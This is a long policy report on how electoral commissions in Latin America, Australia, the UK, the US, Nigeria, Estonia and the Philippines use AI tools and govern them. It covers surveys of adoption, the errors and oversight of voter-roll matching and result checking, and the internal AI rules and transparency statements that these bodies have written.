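# How national electoral commissions have adopted, restricted and monitored AI tools

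## What electoral commissions do and where AI enters their work

An electoral commission is the public body that runs or supervises a country's elections. Some countries give the job to a court or an institute, such as Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) or Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE), and the word "commission" covers those too. Commission staff use artificial intelligence (AI) for anything from drafting letters to comparing voter records. Parties, candidates and anonymous accounts also use it to make campaign material that the commission may have to police.

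Polling day is a small part of an electoral commission's work. Long before it, officials maintain the electoral roll, the official list of people entitled to vote, by adding new citizens and school-leavers, updating the details of people who move and removing people who have died. They also register candidates, tell voters how and where to vote, find polling places, hire staff and ship ballot papers. They then run the voting, count the ballots and announce the results. Somebody also has to check what parties raise and spend, and whether campaigns follow the rules. The Australian Electoral Commission's *AEC Service Charter* lists a fairly typical mix of duties: maintaining the roll, running federal elections and referendums, informing the public, and administering the law on political funding. Other bodies run Australia's state and local elections.

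Much of this is clerical work similar to a tax office's, and vendors sell similar software for it, but mistakes in an election are more serious and harder to correct. The result holds only if the losers accept it, and they have every reason to look for a fault in the roll or the count. Because the date is fixed, a commission may have only a few days to correct an error that a tax office could fix over the summer. If officials wrongly strike a citizen off the roll, they cannot restore the lost vote after the election. Because ballots are secret, nobody can tell whose paper is whose once it is in the box, and a court that finds serious mistakes can do little short of ordering a new election.

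Software that errs on only one record in a thousand would still get 50,000 wrong on an electoral roll of 50 million people. Fernández Gibaja argues in *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* (2025) that small mistakes are tolerable in a chatbot that recommends restaurants but not in the work of an electoral authority, whose main asset is trust. Fernández Gibaja leads work on digitalisation at International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises election authorities, and draws on talks with officials from more than 70 countries. The argument is an informed judgement and is not based on measurements of how much trust a given error loses.

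### Four designs

Commissions differ in how much of the job they hold, and so in which decisions about AI are theirs to make.

Australia and India have independent commissions that run national elections. Australia's began in 1902 as a branch of the Department of Home Affairs and became an independent statutory authority on 21 February 1984, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *The AEC's role*. It still answers to committees of parliament. India's constitution gives its Election Commission control over the electoral rolls and over elections to parliament and the state legislatures. Mexico, the Philippines and South Korea have similar systems. In all five countries, a central body can choose one tool and use it nationwide, so its mistakes can also affect the whole country.

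In the United Kingdom, local officials run elections and the Electoral Commission oversees their work. Local authorities appoint the returning officers who conduct the poll, and an electoral registration officer compiles each local register, according to ACE Project, an online reference work on elections. The Electoral Commission, which dates from November 2000, sets performance standards for registration officers, as Law Wales explains. It also checks returning officers' work and publishes reports on donations and spending, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *What does the Electoral Commission do?*. The Commission can therefore advise on software for registers and counts, but local officials would use it.

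A separate branch of Brazil's judiciary, the Electoral Justice, runs the country's elections. It keeps the electoral roll, operates the voting machines, announces results and decides the lawsuits that follow. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which heads this branch, also writes campaign rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management* (Juneja, 2024), an International IDEA guide, describes three main legal frameworks for AI that affect elections: a European Union act, an American executive order and the TSE's regulations. Only the TSE's regulations came from an electoral body. The TSE also judges campaigns that break its rules, which lets it act quickly but leaves little outside check on its power.

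States and counties, rather than a national body, run elections in the United States. Juneja attributes the large share of American examples in the guide to this structure and to the number of AI companies in the country. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which Congress created in 2002, distributes federal grants, certifies voting machines against voluntary guidelines and gives advice. A county clerk who wants to try a chatbot does not have to follow that advice. A separate agency, the Federal Election Commission, oversees party finance in federal races.

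### User and overseer

An electoral commission can test its own AI tools, restrict them to a few staff or switch them off. It needs different powers to oversee campaigns' use of AI, because it does not control their software and they may not want to obey. AAP's *Voters should be warned about AI-generated election ads* reported that Tom Rogers, then Australia's electoral commissioner, told a Senate inquiry in 2024 that all AI-generated election material should carry a clear warning. At the same hearing, Rogers conceded that the commission had neither the tools nor the laws to tackle artificial disinformation online.

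Electoral commissions usually worry about other people misusing AI, but their own use of it can raise similar concerns. After Mexico's judicial elections of 1 June 2025, INE thanked voters in a TikTok video that used the voice of José Lavat, a dead actor who had dubbed Robert De Niro and Al Pacino into Spanish. Local media reported that Lavat's family had not consented, and voice actors protested in the streets of Mexico City, according to the AFP story in Digital Journal, *Mexican voice actors demand regulation on AI voice cloning*. The video comes close to being a deepfake, which is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

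International IDEA's *Country Profile* of Mexico, which wrongly identifies Lavat as a local musician, describes the episode as a key reason INE wrote standard procedures for its own use of AI. A year later, back in its oversight role, INE (2026) advised radio and television newsrooms to tell their audiences when a presenter, voice or avatar is AI-generated, and to disclose any other AI content that people could confuse with real events or statements. The advice, issued ahead of the 2026–27 federal election, is not binding.

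Australia's version is milder. The Australian Electoral Commission disclosed in February 2026 that some of its graphic designers use AI to generate educational images, and its published account contains no rule on labelling them. A drawing of a ballot box is not deceptive, and Rogers had election material in mind, but a commission that wants parties to label everything can argue for that more easily if it labels its own images.

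### Six areas of possible use

*Inteligencia artificial y gestión electoral* (Gómez and Martínez Elebi, 2026), a study for International IDEA, sorts the possible uses of AI inside a commission into six areas. The examples below come from the ten Latin American countries it covers, and several are trials or plans.

| Area | The work | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll and identity | Register voters, find duplicates, confirm who someone is | Colombia's national registry applies facial biometrics at elections | In use |
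| Logistics | Place polling stations, assign staff, estimate costs | Mexico's INE looks at tools for siting polling stations and predicting turnout | Exploratory |
| Supervision | Follow campaigns, parties and candidates | INE develops models that flag odd spending by parties for its auditors | In development |
| Voter services | Answer questions about the election | Costa Rica's electoral tribunal runs a chatbot about candidates, which it developed with the University of Costa Rica | In use |
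| Information environment | Look for false or misleading content online | The Dominican Republic's electoral board follows social media with a monitoring tool | Pilot |
| Results | Count, check tallies, audit afterwards | Argentina's electoral directorate turned upside-down scans of tally sheets the right way up | Used in 2025 |

Mistakes are much more serious in some rows than in others. A poor turnout forecast causes a queue, while a wrong match on the roll can stop someone from voting. International IDEA's *From pilot to policy* similarly rates most current applications as low-risk and places the newer dangers in roll management, counting and contact with voters. Argentina's directorate took only a small step into these sensitive areas, deliberately limiting its tool to rotating scans, helping with automated reading and spotting possible inconsistencies.

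Some work fits the scheme badly. INE receives as many as 2,000 letters a day, and its lawyers use AI to sort them and draft replies, which they then review. Any ministry does this kind of office work. Gómez and Martínez Elebi also did not study how electoral authorities use AI when deciding cases. Deciding cases is a large part of the job for a body like Brazil's TSE.

Electoral commissions that monitor election information with AI both use the technology and oversee what others say. Argentina's National Electoral Chamber, a court with electoral duties, has explored monitoring tools. It is concerned about lies that candidates tell about each other and about stories that could erode confidence in the legality of the election. Those stories are often about the electoral authorities, so a commission that chooses software to search for them is supervising speech while defending its own reputation.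 Some of the posts it finds will be dangerous falsehoods and others will be fair complaints, and the commission has an interest in how they are classified.

### The software

Four kinds of program do most of this work, and they fail in different ways.

The oldest tools follow fixed rules that a programmer writes and a computer applies to every record. Matching software often works this way, for example by flagging any two entries on the roll that share a name and a date of birth. Anyone can inspect such a rule and repeat the result, but the rule can still be a bad one. Among 1,000 people with the same name, there are 499,500 possible pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, some 23 of those pairs will share a birth date by chance. Each of these pairs is a false positive, two different voters whom the tool wrongly flags.

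American officials once used a tool called Crosscheck to compare voter lists. Research cited by Juneja found that it risked removing at least 300 eligible voters for every double vote it prevented. Names also cluster by community, so the false positives do too. India's commission has run software over its rolls to flag inconsistent entries, and the consequences need separate discussion.

Optical character recognition turns the image of a printed or handwritten mark into data. A scanner photographs the paper, and a program finds the box where the mark should be and identifies the shape as a character, such as a 1 or a 7. A well-designed system passes doubtful shapes to a person. Some programs use fixed descriptions of shapes, and others learn the shapes from examples. Both have difficulty with faint pencil and unusual handwriting.

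Developers train a learned model on examples with known answers instead of writing the rule themselves. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers come close to the known ones. The output is usually a probability, such as 0.93 that two records belong to the same person, and an official has to choose the cut-off above which records are flagged. A lower cut-off catches more real duplicates but also wrongly flags more voters. The Electronic Registration Information Center, which compares records for a group of American states, uses machine learning to identify likely double registrations and sends them to state officials as recommendations.

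Some learned models are easier to explain than others. Juneja points out that a simple regression gives a clear formula from input to output, while a deep neural network obscures how it reached its result. This matters when a voter asks why a system singled them out, because a commission can fully explain a decision made by a fixed rule but can say very little about one made by a deep network.

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Its typical failure is a fluent but false answer. INE's voter chatbot, INÉS, contains no AI. It gives preset answers and sends harder questions elsewhere, though on a phone screen it would look much the same as a chatbot built on a language model. INE would like a language model that could serve speakers of Mexico's nearly 300 languages, but it has held back because such models tend to make more errors in languages with few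 speakers.

### What counts as AI

Commissions disagree about which of these programs are AI, and so do the organisations that advise them. Juneja uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Juneja reads this as including linear regression and probabilistic pattern matching, and therefore concludes that AI is not new to elections. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) takes the same view in *From Promise to Practice* (2026), which describes pattern detection, ballot reading and biometric systems as AI-driven tools that authorities have long used.

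Several commissions define AI differently. Costa Rica's tribunal has its own systems for transmitting preliminary results and for biometric identification, and regards many of these applications as automation, not AI in the strict sense. Colombia's registry, by contrast, reports its facial biometrics as AI. The Australian Electoral Commission describes voting and counting as manual and names coding and office assistants as its main AI tools. It also scans Senate ballot papers with optical recognition software to read the preferences, and people verify every result. International IDEA's *Country Profile* of Australia calls this software rule-based. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Victorian Electoral Commission's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* goes further and promises that AI is "never used to run elections", though what that rules out depends on how AI is defined.

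This report counts rule-based software as AI whenever it sorts voters or ballots, because a program's effect on people is a better test than how it was built. Crosscheck, for example, matched voters on name and birth date, and a voter who loses a registration to such a crude match is no better off because the program never learned anything. There is a decent case for a narrower definition. Gómez and Martínez Elebi argue that a system which carries out predetermined rules does not necessarily pose the same risks as one that learns from data or judges biometric likeness, and the label would be uninformative if a commission applied it to every database. The report leaves out software that does not sort voters or ballots, such as a spreadsheet that adds up costs.

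## What surveys of commissions say about their use of AI

Most of what researchers know about AI inside electoral commissions comes from surveying the people who work there. They have surveyed whole institutions in Latin America, individual staff in the Philippines and local officials in the United States. The answers differ, partly because the surveys had different kinds of respondents.

### Thirteen authorities in Latin America

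The most detailed survey of institutions is Gómez and Martínez Elebi's, published in July 2026. OBSERVACOM, a Latin American observatory of media and internet regulation, carried out the research for International IDEA. Thirteen electoral authorities in ten countries filled in an online questionnaire: two each in Argentina, Colombia and the Dominican Republic, and one each in Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay. The researchers then held seven interviews of 45 minutes to an hour with officials from six of those countries. The survey does not cover Brazil, which has the region's largest electorate.

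In the questionnaire, each respondent chose between active use, a pilot, exploration and no use for each of six areas of possible use, and could add a short description. Gómez and Martínez Elebi split the areas into twelve practices, such as estimating costs or checking identity documents, and made a colour-coded grid of practices by authority. Dark green marks active use, light green marks anything at the pilot or exploratory stage, and white marks no activity. They gave no totals, but their country chapters allow a rough count, though some placements are a matter of judgement.

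| Area | In active use | Pilot or exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Voter services and communication | Argentina (directorate), Chile, Colombia (registry), Costa Rica, Mexico | Panama |
| Information environment | Chile, Costa Rica | Argentina (chamber), Dominican Republic (board), Mexico, Panama |
| Results | Argentina (directorate), Chile | Mexico |
| Roll and identity | Colombia (registry) | Panama |
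| Logistics | Colombia (registry) | Mexico |
| Supervision of campaigns | None | Argentina (chamber), Colombia (council), Mexico, Panama |

By this count, five authorities had at least one tool in active use and four were only piloting or exploring tools. The other four had nothing in any of the six areas: the authorities of Bolivia and Uruguay, the Dominican Republic's electoral tribunal, and Ecuador's electoral council. Ecuador's council was testing AI, but only for network security.

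Gómez and Martínez Elebi conclude that authorities mostly use AI for support and have not let it make any central electoral decisions. The most common tools, voter chatbots and software for making images, videos and explanatory texts, fit that conclusion, though Chile and Colombia have gone further.

Chile's Electoral Service, Servel, still counts votes by hand but uses AI to look for errors afterwards. Its software compares parallel computer tallies as results come in, and checks the numbers that staff typed against scanned tally sheets. If the software gets something wrong, it raises a false alarm or misses a typing error, and officials can still go back to the tally sheet.

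Independent candidates in Colombia have to collect signatures, and in a recent election they submitted more than 26 million. The national registry built a tool that reads the forms with optical character recognition, compares them with official databases, and flags duplicates and unusual patterns for specialists to review. According to the registry, the tool cut processing time significantly and people still intervened at the key stages. Gómez and Martínez Elebi do not report how much time the tool saved or how many genuine signatures it flagged. If reviewers tend to accept its flags, the tool could help keep a candidate off the ballot, which makes this use more sensitive than clerical support.

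### What pushes commissions towards AI

Gómez and Martínez Elebi also found that fear of disinformation drives adoption. Authorities in seven of the ten countries had built or were exploring tools to monitor social media and online campaigns, and several named manipulated content or politicians' use of AI as the reason. Servel analyses online conversation to spot risks early and shape its own publicity. Colombia's National Electoral Council, the sister body of the registry, said it was exploring AI because of disinformation and security incidents.

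The questionnaire may have exaggerated this motive. It listed four recent events that might have influenced an authority's approach: the use of AI by politicians, disinformation, regulatory change and security incidents. Respondents had to write any different reason under "other". Workload was not on the list, yet it seems to explain a lot. Colombia's registry said it adopted AI mainly to make its procedures more efficient. In Costa Rica, officials told the researchers that checking thousands of local candidacies and preparing hundreds of different ballot papers by hand might soon become unmanageable. In their recommendations, Gómez and Martínez Elebi say AI has entered the region's commissions mainly through monitoring. This seems inconsistent with their country chapters, where five authorities use AI for voter services or communication and only two actively use it for monitoring.

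The study's claim that digitalisation alone does not predict adoption is plausible, but its survey offers only weak evidence for it. Respondents rated the digitalisation of their country's electoral processes on a scale from very low to very high. Four of the five active users reported a high level, and none of the three authorities that reported a medium level had a tool in active use. The study gives no rating for Argentina's directorate. So in this small group, high digitalisation and active use of AI tend to go together. Ecuador is the clear exception, as it is highly digitised but does not use AI in its electoral work.

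Commissions also have different reasons for holding back on AI. Bolivia's tribunal said it lacked the technology. Panama's tribunal ran out of time and money to launch a chatbot for its last election, and it weighs the cost of any tool against other electoral needs. It still updates the voter roll through the civil registry and leaves the count to the citizens who staff the polling tables.

### Estonia, Nigeria and Pakistan

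Estonia is a more convincing exception than Ecuador. International IDEA profiled Estonia and eight other countries in 2026 for an online library created with partners including Microsoft and Arizona State University. For each profile, the organisation interviewed the commission's AI specialists and checked their accounts against internal documents and public sources.

Estonians have been able to vote online since 2005, and by the 2023 parliamentary election this was the most popular way to vote. Yet according to International IDEA, the State Electoral Office uses AI only for administrative work. Staff take notes and edit documents with Microsoft Copilot. For complaints, a legal search tool called ExtendLaw finds the relevant provisions and Supreme Court rulings, and legal experts write the reply. The office is considering AI for answering voters' routine questions and directing their calls,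 but has no plans to use it in voting. Data protection is the main obstacle. After each election, officials destroy all the personal data they collected, so training a tool on voters' records could breach electoral law.

Nigeria has weak digital infrastructure, with poor internet connections in rural areas, but its Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) uses AI for both the voter roll and the results. INEC uses facial recognition to check for duplicate registrations before it issues voter cards. International IDEA reports that after a registration drive in 2021–22, the system processed about 12.3 million new registrations and identified more than 2.78 million, over one in five, as invalid and in need of review. Officers make the final decision on each removal, and the system records their names and the time.

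The newspaper story that International IDEA cites for the figure reports in its headline that INEC "delists 2.78m registrants". If INEC removed as many registrants as the software flagged, the officers overturned almost none of the flags. But the figure may cover only cases the officers had already confirmed. The profile does not specify which, so readers cannot tell from it how much the officers' review corrected.

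INEC also uses AI to compare the result on each polling unit's paper sheet with the figure sent to its public results portal, before anyone adds up the totals. In the 2023 general election, a configuration error stopped the presidential results from uploading to the portal. INEC set up an AI division in May 2025, and its plans for 2025–27 also include a voter chatbot, a disinformation detector, a tool for distributing staff and materials, and an internal search system. TechCabal's *Nigeria’s 2027 election may be decided by algorithms before anyone votes* reports that some outside researchers warned at an event that Nigeria lacks the institutions to manage AI in elections responsibly.

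According to International IDEA, Pakistan's commission had few AI systems in full operation in early 2026 but was designing, buying and piloting others that would affect core voting arrangements. So the Latin American pattern of starting with less sensitive tasks is not universal. Nigeria's commission used facial matching years before it had an AI division, which suggests that some commissions first take on sensitive tasks through biometric systems and only later describe those systems as AI.

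International IDEA concludes from the nine profiles that commissions are making a "universal shift" from scattered experiments to developed strategies. The profiles cannot establish that, because they cover only commissions that agreed to discuss their AI work, and a commission with not much to report has little reason to agree to an interview.

### Staff in the Philippines

A commission's leaders may not know how their staff use AI. In 2025 the Philippine Commission on Elections (COMELEC) surveyed its staff nationwide about this and received more than a thousand responses from headquarters and regional offices. International IDEA reports that nearly half of the respondents used AI for their daily work, chiefly administrative, communications and technical staff and managers. Staff across the commission use language models to draft memoranda, summarise reports and compare texts.

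The vast majority of respondents wanted COMELEC to permit AI tools. Most also agreed that a person should guide any automation, especially where it affects decisions. International IDEA does not give exact percentages or say how many people received the questionnaire. Employees who avoid AI may have been less inclined to answer, but those who feared a ban also had a reason to keep quiet, so the results could be biased in either direction.

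All this use came before COMELEC had rules for AI in its own offices. It had already regulated AI in election campaigns, but it did not hold the planning sessions meant to produce buying standards, limits on use and a requirement for human oversight in its offices until February 2026. The delay matters most for personal data, because a later rule cannot undo the disclosure when someone pastes a voter's complaint into a public chatbot.

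Unsupervised use of AI by staff is also a concern in Latin America, and a questionnaire that collects one answer per institution can easily miss it. In Costa Rica, Gómez and Martínez Elebi found officials using AI on their own initiative to plan logistics and the delivery of materials, without internal guidelines. Panama's tribunal does not use AI in its core electoral work but worries about staff using open tools unsupervised. If COMELEC had filled in the Latin American questionnaire before surveying its staff, it might have answered "no" in several areas where its employees were already using AI.

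### Local officials in the United States

In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026), 16 per cent of respondents, roughly 130 people, said they used AI in their work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed 8,760 local election officials in the United States, and 834 answered between 27 January and 26 February 2026. The claim that 16 per cent of American election offices use AI comes from this survey, and one of the Center's own slides refers to adoption "at election offices", but the figure is a share of officials. An official who does not use AI may have a colleague in the same office who does.

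The Center weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, and reports a margin of error of three percentage points. That margin accounts for random sampling error, but not for the possibility that the nine in ten officials who did not reply to the email differ from those who did, for example by being busier or less comfortable with computers.

The trend in AI use is more reliable than the level in any one year, because the Brennan Center has asked similar officials in a similar way each year. The share using AI was 5 per cent in one survey (Brennan Center, 2024) and 8 per cent a year later (Brennan Center, 2025). The later rise from 8 to 16 per cent in the latest survey is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (Brennan Center, 2026) lists the most common uses as drafting social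 media posts and press releases and making graphics.

The share of officials who wanted government guidance on AI in election administration also rose, from 31 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent in 2026, when 19 per cent did not want it. The share who had been approached by companies selling AI rose from 11 per cent in 2024 to 15 and then 19 per cent. In each year, more officials had been approached than used the technology. Nearly two-thirds feared that AI would make their job harder or more dangerous.

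### Comparing the answers

International IDEA's *What does electoral AI look like in practice?* lists the uses of AI that commissions in Africa, Asia-Pacific and the Balkans reported in a survey, including multilingual chatbots, voter authentication, social media monitoring and results management. It gives no sample size or percentages. The respondents were probably workshop participants, since the three regions match those of the organisation's first three workshops.

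International IDEA's *What Have we Learned About AI in Elections?* found that a third of the organisations participating in five workshops used AI in election work. The participating organisations included civil society groups as well as commissions. According to International IDEA's *AI Literacy for Electoral Actors*, participants in Kuala Lumpur were more optimistic than those in Tirana, who worried more about disinformation.

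| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gómez and Martínez Elebi | 13 electoral authorities | 5 had a tool in active use |
| COMELEC staff survey | More than 1,000 employees | Nearly half used it in daily work |
| Brennan Center, 2026 | 834 local officials | 16 per cent used it in their work |
| International IDEA workshops | Commissions and civil society groups | A third of organisations used it |

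These numbers are a poor basis for ranking countries. An institution can truthfully report that it does not use AI even if half its staff do, and another can count as a user because one person in its press office uses it. The Latin American sample is so small that one authority changing its answer would move the share by almost eight percentage points.

Respondents also differed on what counts as AI. The Latin American questionnaire does not define the term, so each official applied their own definition. Colombia's registry counted its biometric system, but Costa Rica's tribunal did not count its own. If it had, the number of authorities actively using AI for the electoral roll and voter identity would have risen from one to two. Even International IDEA's account of its workshops describes Mexico's chatbot, which gives preset answers, as AI-powered.

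Who filled in the form also matters. In Chile it was the head of communications, in Mexico the head of the computing unit, and at the Dominican tribunal a magistrate's assistant. A head of communications will naturally think of chatbots and social media before server security. In Chile the researchers corrected for this by also interviewing the heads of technology, information security and citizen services, but they interviewed no one at six of the authorities. The list of respondents omits two of the thirteen authorities, Colombia's council and the Dominican electoral board, though the country chapters describe both.

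Officials have reasons to describe their own projects favorably. COMELEC told International IDEA that monitoring social media around the 2025 elections had significantly reduced the spread of harmful narratives, but the published profile has no numbers to support this. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Case Studies for Election Officials* (2026) draws only on offices that used AI successfully, so it leaves out clerks who tried a tool and gave it up. Self-ratings of skill are even weaker evidence. In the ASU AI & Elections Clinic's *Learning Curve*, American election officials rated their confidence in understanding AI at 4.81 out of 10 before a one-hour presentation and 6.98 afterwards. Nobody tested whether their understanding had improved, and the clinic does not say how many people took part.

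An institution's statements are easier to believe when they reflect badly on it. Costa Rica's tribunal had nothing to gain by saying that its staff were using AI without guidelines, and Colombia's registry said its main obstacle was its employees' distrust.

The surveys used different methods but had a few findings in common. Almost everywhere, the everyday uses of AI are drafting, summarising and publicity. The people who use it want a person to make the final decision. AI has also come into use before adequate rules were in place. Nearly half of American officials want guidance they do not yet have, COMELEC began planning its internal rules after its staff had adopted the tools, and fewer than one in five workshop respondents said their organisation had a human rights or ethics review for new technology.

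The Latin American questionnaire asked whether authorities assess risks and whether people harmed by a tool have any means of redress. It did not ask how often the tools were wrong, which commissions could have answered only if they had recorded the errors.

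## Rules commissions have written for their own use of AI

Staff at the Philippine commission were using AI before it had written rules for them to follow. Five other electoral bodies have now written at least some rules. Mexico's INE adopted formal internal guidelines. The Australian Electoral Commission and its counterpart in the state of Victoria published transparency statements, which describe the AI tools an agency uses, what it uses them for and who is accountable for them. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission wrote a compliance plan for the White House budget office. The policy of the United Kingdom's Electoral Commission was still a draft in early 2026.

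### Mexico

INE adopted its guidelines in August 2025, two months after the TikTok video that used the voice of the dead actor José Lavat. By mid-July, voice actors protesting over the video were asking for a law against cloning voices without permission, according to the OECD's *Mexican Voice Actors Protest AI Voice Cloning After Unauthorized Use by INE* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor with an AI-written summary. Lili Barba, who leads an association of commercial announcers, told AFP that the law should treat a voice as a biometric, in a story carried by Hürriyet Daily News. Two months is quick for a regulation of this scope, so INE may have begun drafting before the video appeared, in which case the scandal sped up the work.

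Universidad de los Andes, a Colombian university that archives AI rules from the region, says the guidelines of Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) cover the development, adoption, validation and responsible use of AI systems. International IDEA describes INE as the first government authority in Mexico to adopt a nationwide policy of this kind.

The main rule for ordinary employees is that they may use only tools INE has already approved, and only on the terms in the guidelines. Gómez and Martínez Elebi add that INE restricts what sensitive information staff may enter and limits the use of open tools. A department that wants a new tool must get a technical opinion from INE's technology governance group before a committee decides on it. The group was already responsible for assessing technological risk before INE wrote any AI rules. INE's *Acuerdo de la Junta General Ejecutiva del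 Instituto Nacional Electoral* (2025), a decision on the design of its digital services, traces the group's duties to a manual that the executive board first approved in 2020.

INE's AI unit advises departments on whether AI suits a particular process, and judges each proposal against principles such as traceability, non-discrimination and data protection. Under INE's guidelines, AI complements staff and its use requires human oversight, particularly where a decision affects people's ability to exercise their democratic rights. In January 2026 INE began training staff across the institution to review AI results critically.

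These rules only partly deal with what went wrong in the Lavat video. According to International IDEA, INE now authorises specific tools, models and applications. Neither International IDEA's profile nor the Latin American study mentions a rule requiring consent from the people whose voice or face INE imitates, or from their heirs. If approval covers only the software, a press officer with an approved voice generator could make the same video again.

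How INE will use voters' data in AI is unsettled. INE did not report any use of voters' personal data in AI systems to Gómez and Martínez Elebi. But it is building a "data lake", a large pool of data for future AI systems, which will combine the voter and election data it already holds with data from other public institutions. The two are compatible, since the lake is unfinished and INE could remove identities first. The guidelines will matter much more once the lake is running than they do now, while AI mostly drafts letters.

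### Australia and Victoria

A binding government policy requires Australian federal agencies to publish an AI transparency statement and name an accountable official. The Australian Electoral Commission has revised its statement several times, and the changes are more informative than any single version.

The Australian Electoral Commission declared in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* of 10 January 2025 that it "does not use AI in any electoral process" or in any dealings with the public. It reported one trial of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and was considering a trial of Microsoft's office assistant, also called Copilot. Staff already had access to a private version of the Microsoft tool. The commission said that a person reviewed the AI output in every use it listed.

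By 25 September 2025 the Australian Electoral Commission had removed the sentence about electoral processes. It now described an internal policy that "encourages and assists" staff not to rely on AI content without human review, and not to use AI when dealing with the public. In January it had stated as fact that review took place. The practical difference may be small, because staff still have to follow the policy, but the new wording would make it harder for a voter to hold the commission to its word.

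On 9 February 2026 the Australian Electoral Commission reintroduced a limit in a narrower form, stating that people carry out "key election operations", including voting and counting, manually and in accordance with electoral law. In the same version of the statement, it announced that all staff now had Copilot Chat, a lighter form of the Microsoft assistant. The statement does not define "key", so it is unclear whether the limit covers tasks such as checking an enrolment form, which is plainly part of an electoral process.

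Nothing suggests that the commission had started using AI for enrolment. The limits it described to International IDEA in early 2026 were much broader than those it published. They ruled out AI for casting, counting or tabulating votes, and for decisions about the roll, electoral boundaries, compliance or enforcement. This is the most useful list of forbidden functions that any of the five bodies has given, but it would be more useful in the commission's own statement. The commission publishes the date of its latest update but not what changed. Readers can see the changes only if they kept an old copy or know of the independent website that has stored successive versions since November 2025.

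The commission may relax its ban on AI in dealings with the public, as it is considering AI agents on its website that would answer basic questions and direct people to the right service. The agents could, for example, tell political donors and campaign groups about new disclosure rules, which lower the threshold for declaring a donation from A$16,000 to A$5,000 and so apply to many people who have never had to declare one. Staff would still decide who is entitled to vote and issue the votes, but the commission would have to rewrite its current rule before launching such an agent.

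Two officials share responsibility for AI. The accountable official, who is the first assistant commissioner for the Enterprise Transformation Group, must make sure staff use AI responsibly and notify the government's Digital Transformation Agency of any new high-risk use. The chief information officer is also the chief AI officer and leads its adoption. Separating these roles is sensible because one official with both would tend to favour projects they had started. However, the separation is incomplete, since the accountable official runs the group in charge of transformation.

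Staff must complete an assessment based on a national framework, and have it endorsed, before a new tool goes to senior executives for approval. The commission chose focus groups, staff surveys and a forum for heavy users as its main measures for the Copilot trials. Those methods show whether employees like a tool, but measuring how often it makes mistakes requires checking its output against correct answers.

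The Victorian Electoral Commission, which runs state and local elections, has published the plainest limit. It promises never to use AI to run elections, including determining results, and restricts the technology to administrative functions that do not affect how votes are counted. Voters can understand this promise without knowing about specific AI tools, and breaking it would embarrass the commission.

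The Victorian limit is still open to two readings. Software that compares entries on the roll might count as administrative because it does not affect how anyone counts the votes, but removing a voter from the roll is surely part of running an election. The statement also names no tools and has no date. A good statement would combine Victoria's firm limit with a detailed list of tools like the one the federal commission publishes alongside its more hedged limit.

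### The United Kingdom

The UK's Electoral Commission set up its committees before it finished its written AI policy. International IDEA reports that the policy was in the late stages of drafting in early 2026. The policy will cover how staff label data and which roles can access that data. The commission also follows general data protection principles, such as having a clear purpose for any data an AI system processes and collecting as little data as possible.

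Proposals go first to an AI Working Group, which the chief executive chairs and which includes the heads of the commission's directorates. The group discusses whether teams' ideas are feasible and decides which should go for formal approval to the Portfolio Assurance Board, which oversees technology projects. It also looks for manual jobs that AI could take over, follows the market and talks to suppliers, so the people who search for uses of AI are also the first to judge them. Having the chief executive as chair gives the group authority, but it also means that anyone who doubts a proposal has to say so in front of the chief executive.

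While the policy was in draft, the commission was developing software to read campaign invoices and a tool to monitor the media, and was planning a deepfake detection pilot for the May 2026 elections. Before giving every employee a Copilot licence, it set out to assess the digital literacy of all its staff and train them accordingly.

International IDEA reports that people oversee every process involving AI at the commission. In the media-monitoring project, for example, staff review and correct the tool's reports. The commission wants this review both for accuracy and so that staff keep ownership of their work, because it worries that employees who fear for their jobs will resist new tools. Letting staff edit a newsletter may be enough to reassure them, but catching errors also requires someone to search for articles the software missed.

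### The United States

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission runs no elections and has no dedicated AI staff apart from its chief AI officer, yet its rules are the most procedural of the five. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (September 2025) explains how the agency will meet the White House budget office's requirements for federal agencies that use AI.

The EAC's plan requires staff to record each proposed use in a central inventory, with its purpose, inputs, outputs and safeguards, and to complete a checklist before deployment. A governance board chaired by the chief AI officer reviews the proposals. Its members include the executive director, the general counsel and the heads of finance and information technology. Uses that might count as high-impact go to the commissioners. The chief AI officer must give extra scrutiny to any AI involved in programme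 decisions, dealings with the public or oversight. The EAC also promises a list of approved systems and a yearly public version of the inventory, and its staff policy prohibits certain uses.

The plan also lets the EAC's chair, or someone the chair designates, waive a requirement for a high-impact use after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The chief AI officer logs every waiver, and the agency must certify to the budget office each year that each waiver remains valid. When a supplier will not open its model to inspection, the EAC may rely on monitoring the output and on the supplier's assurances. The plan calls for testing and periodic human review "where feasible".

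The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) gives stricter but non-binding advice to local election offices. Its *AI in Action* (2026), a collection of success stories published in March, advises each office to write a simple policy that requires staff to review all outputs, keep personal information out of prompts, document their use of AI and get approval before posting AI-generated material. It also advises staff to use paid workplace accounts for sensitive work, assume that anything they type could become public, and check every date, deadline, name, number and citation. The guide recommends against starting with legal decisions or mission-critical processes, and includes a sentence offices can add to published text to disclose that AI drafted it and staff checked it.

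Some of this advice comes from errors. One office's transcription tool inserted inappropriate words that nobody had spoken and attributed remarks to the wrong speakers when voices sounded alike. Another office that wanted to forecast turnout first had the AI predict turnout for past days and compared the predictions with the actual figures. The EAC recommends this kind of test whenever an answer is hard to check, and this is the most concrete testing advice in the five sets of rules.

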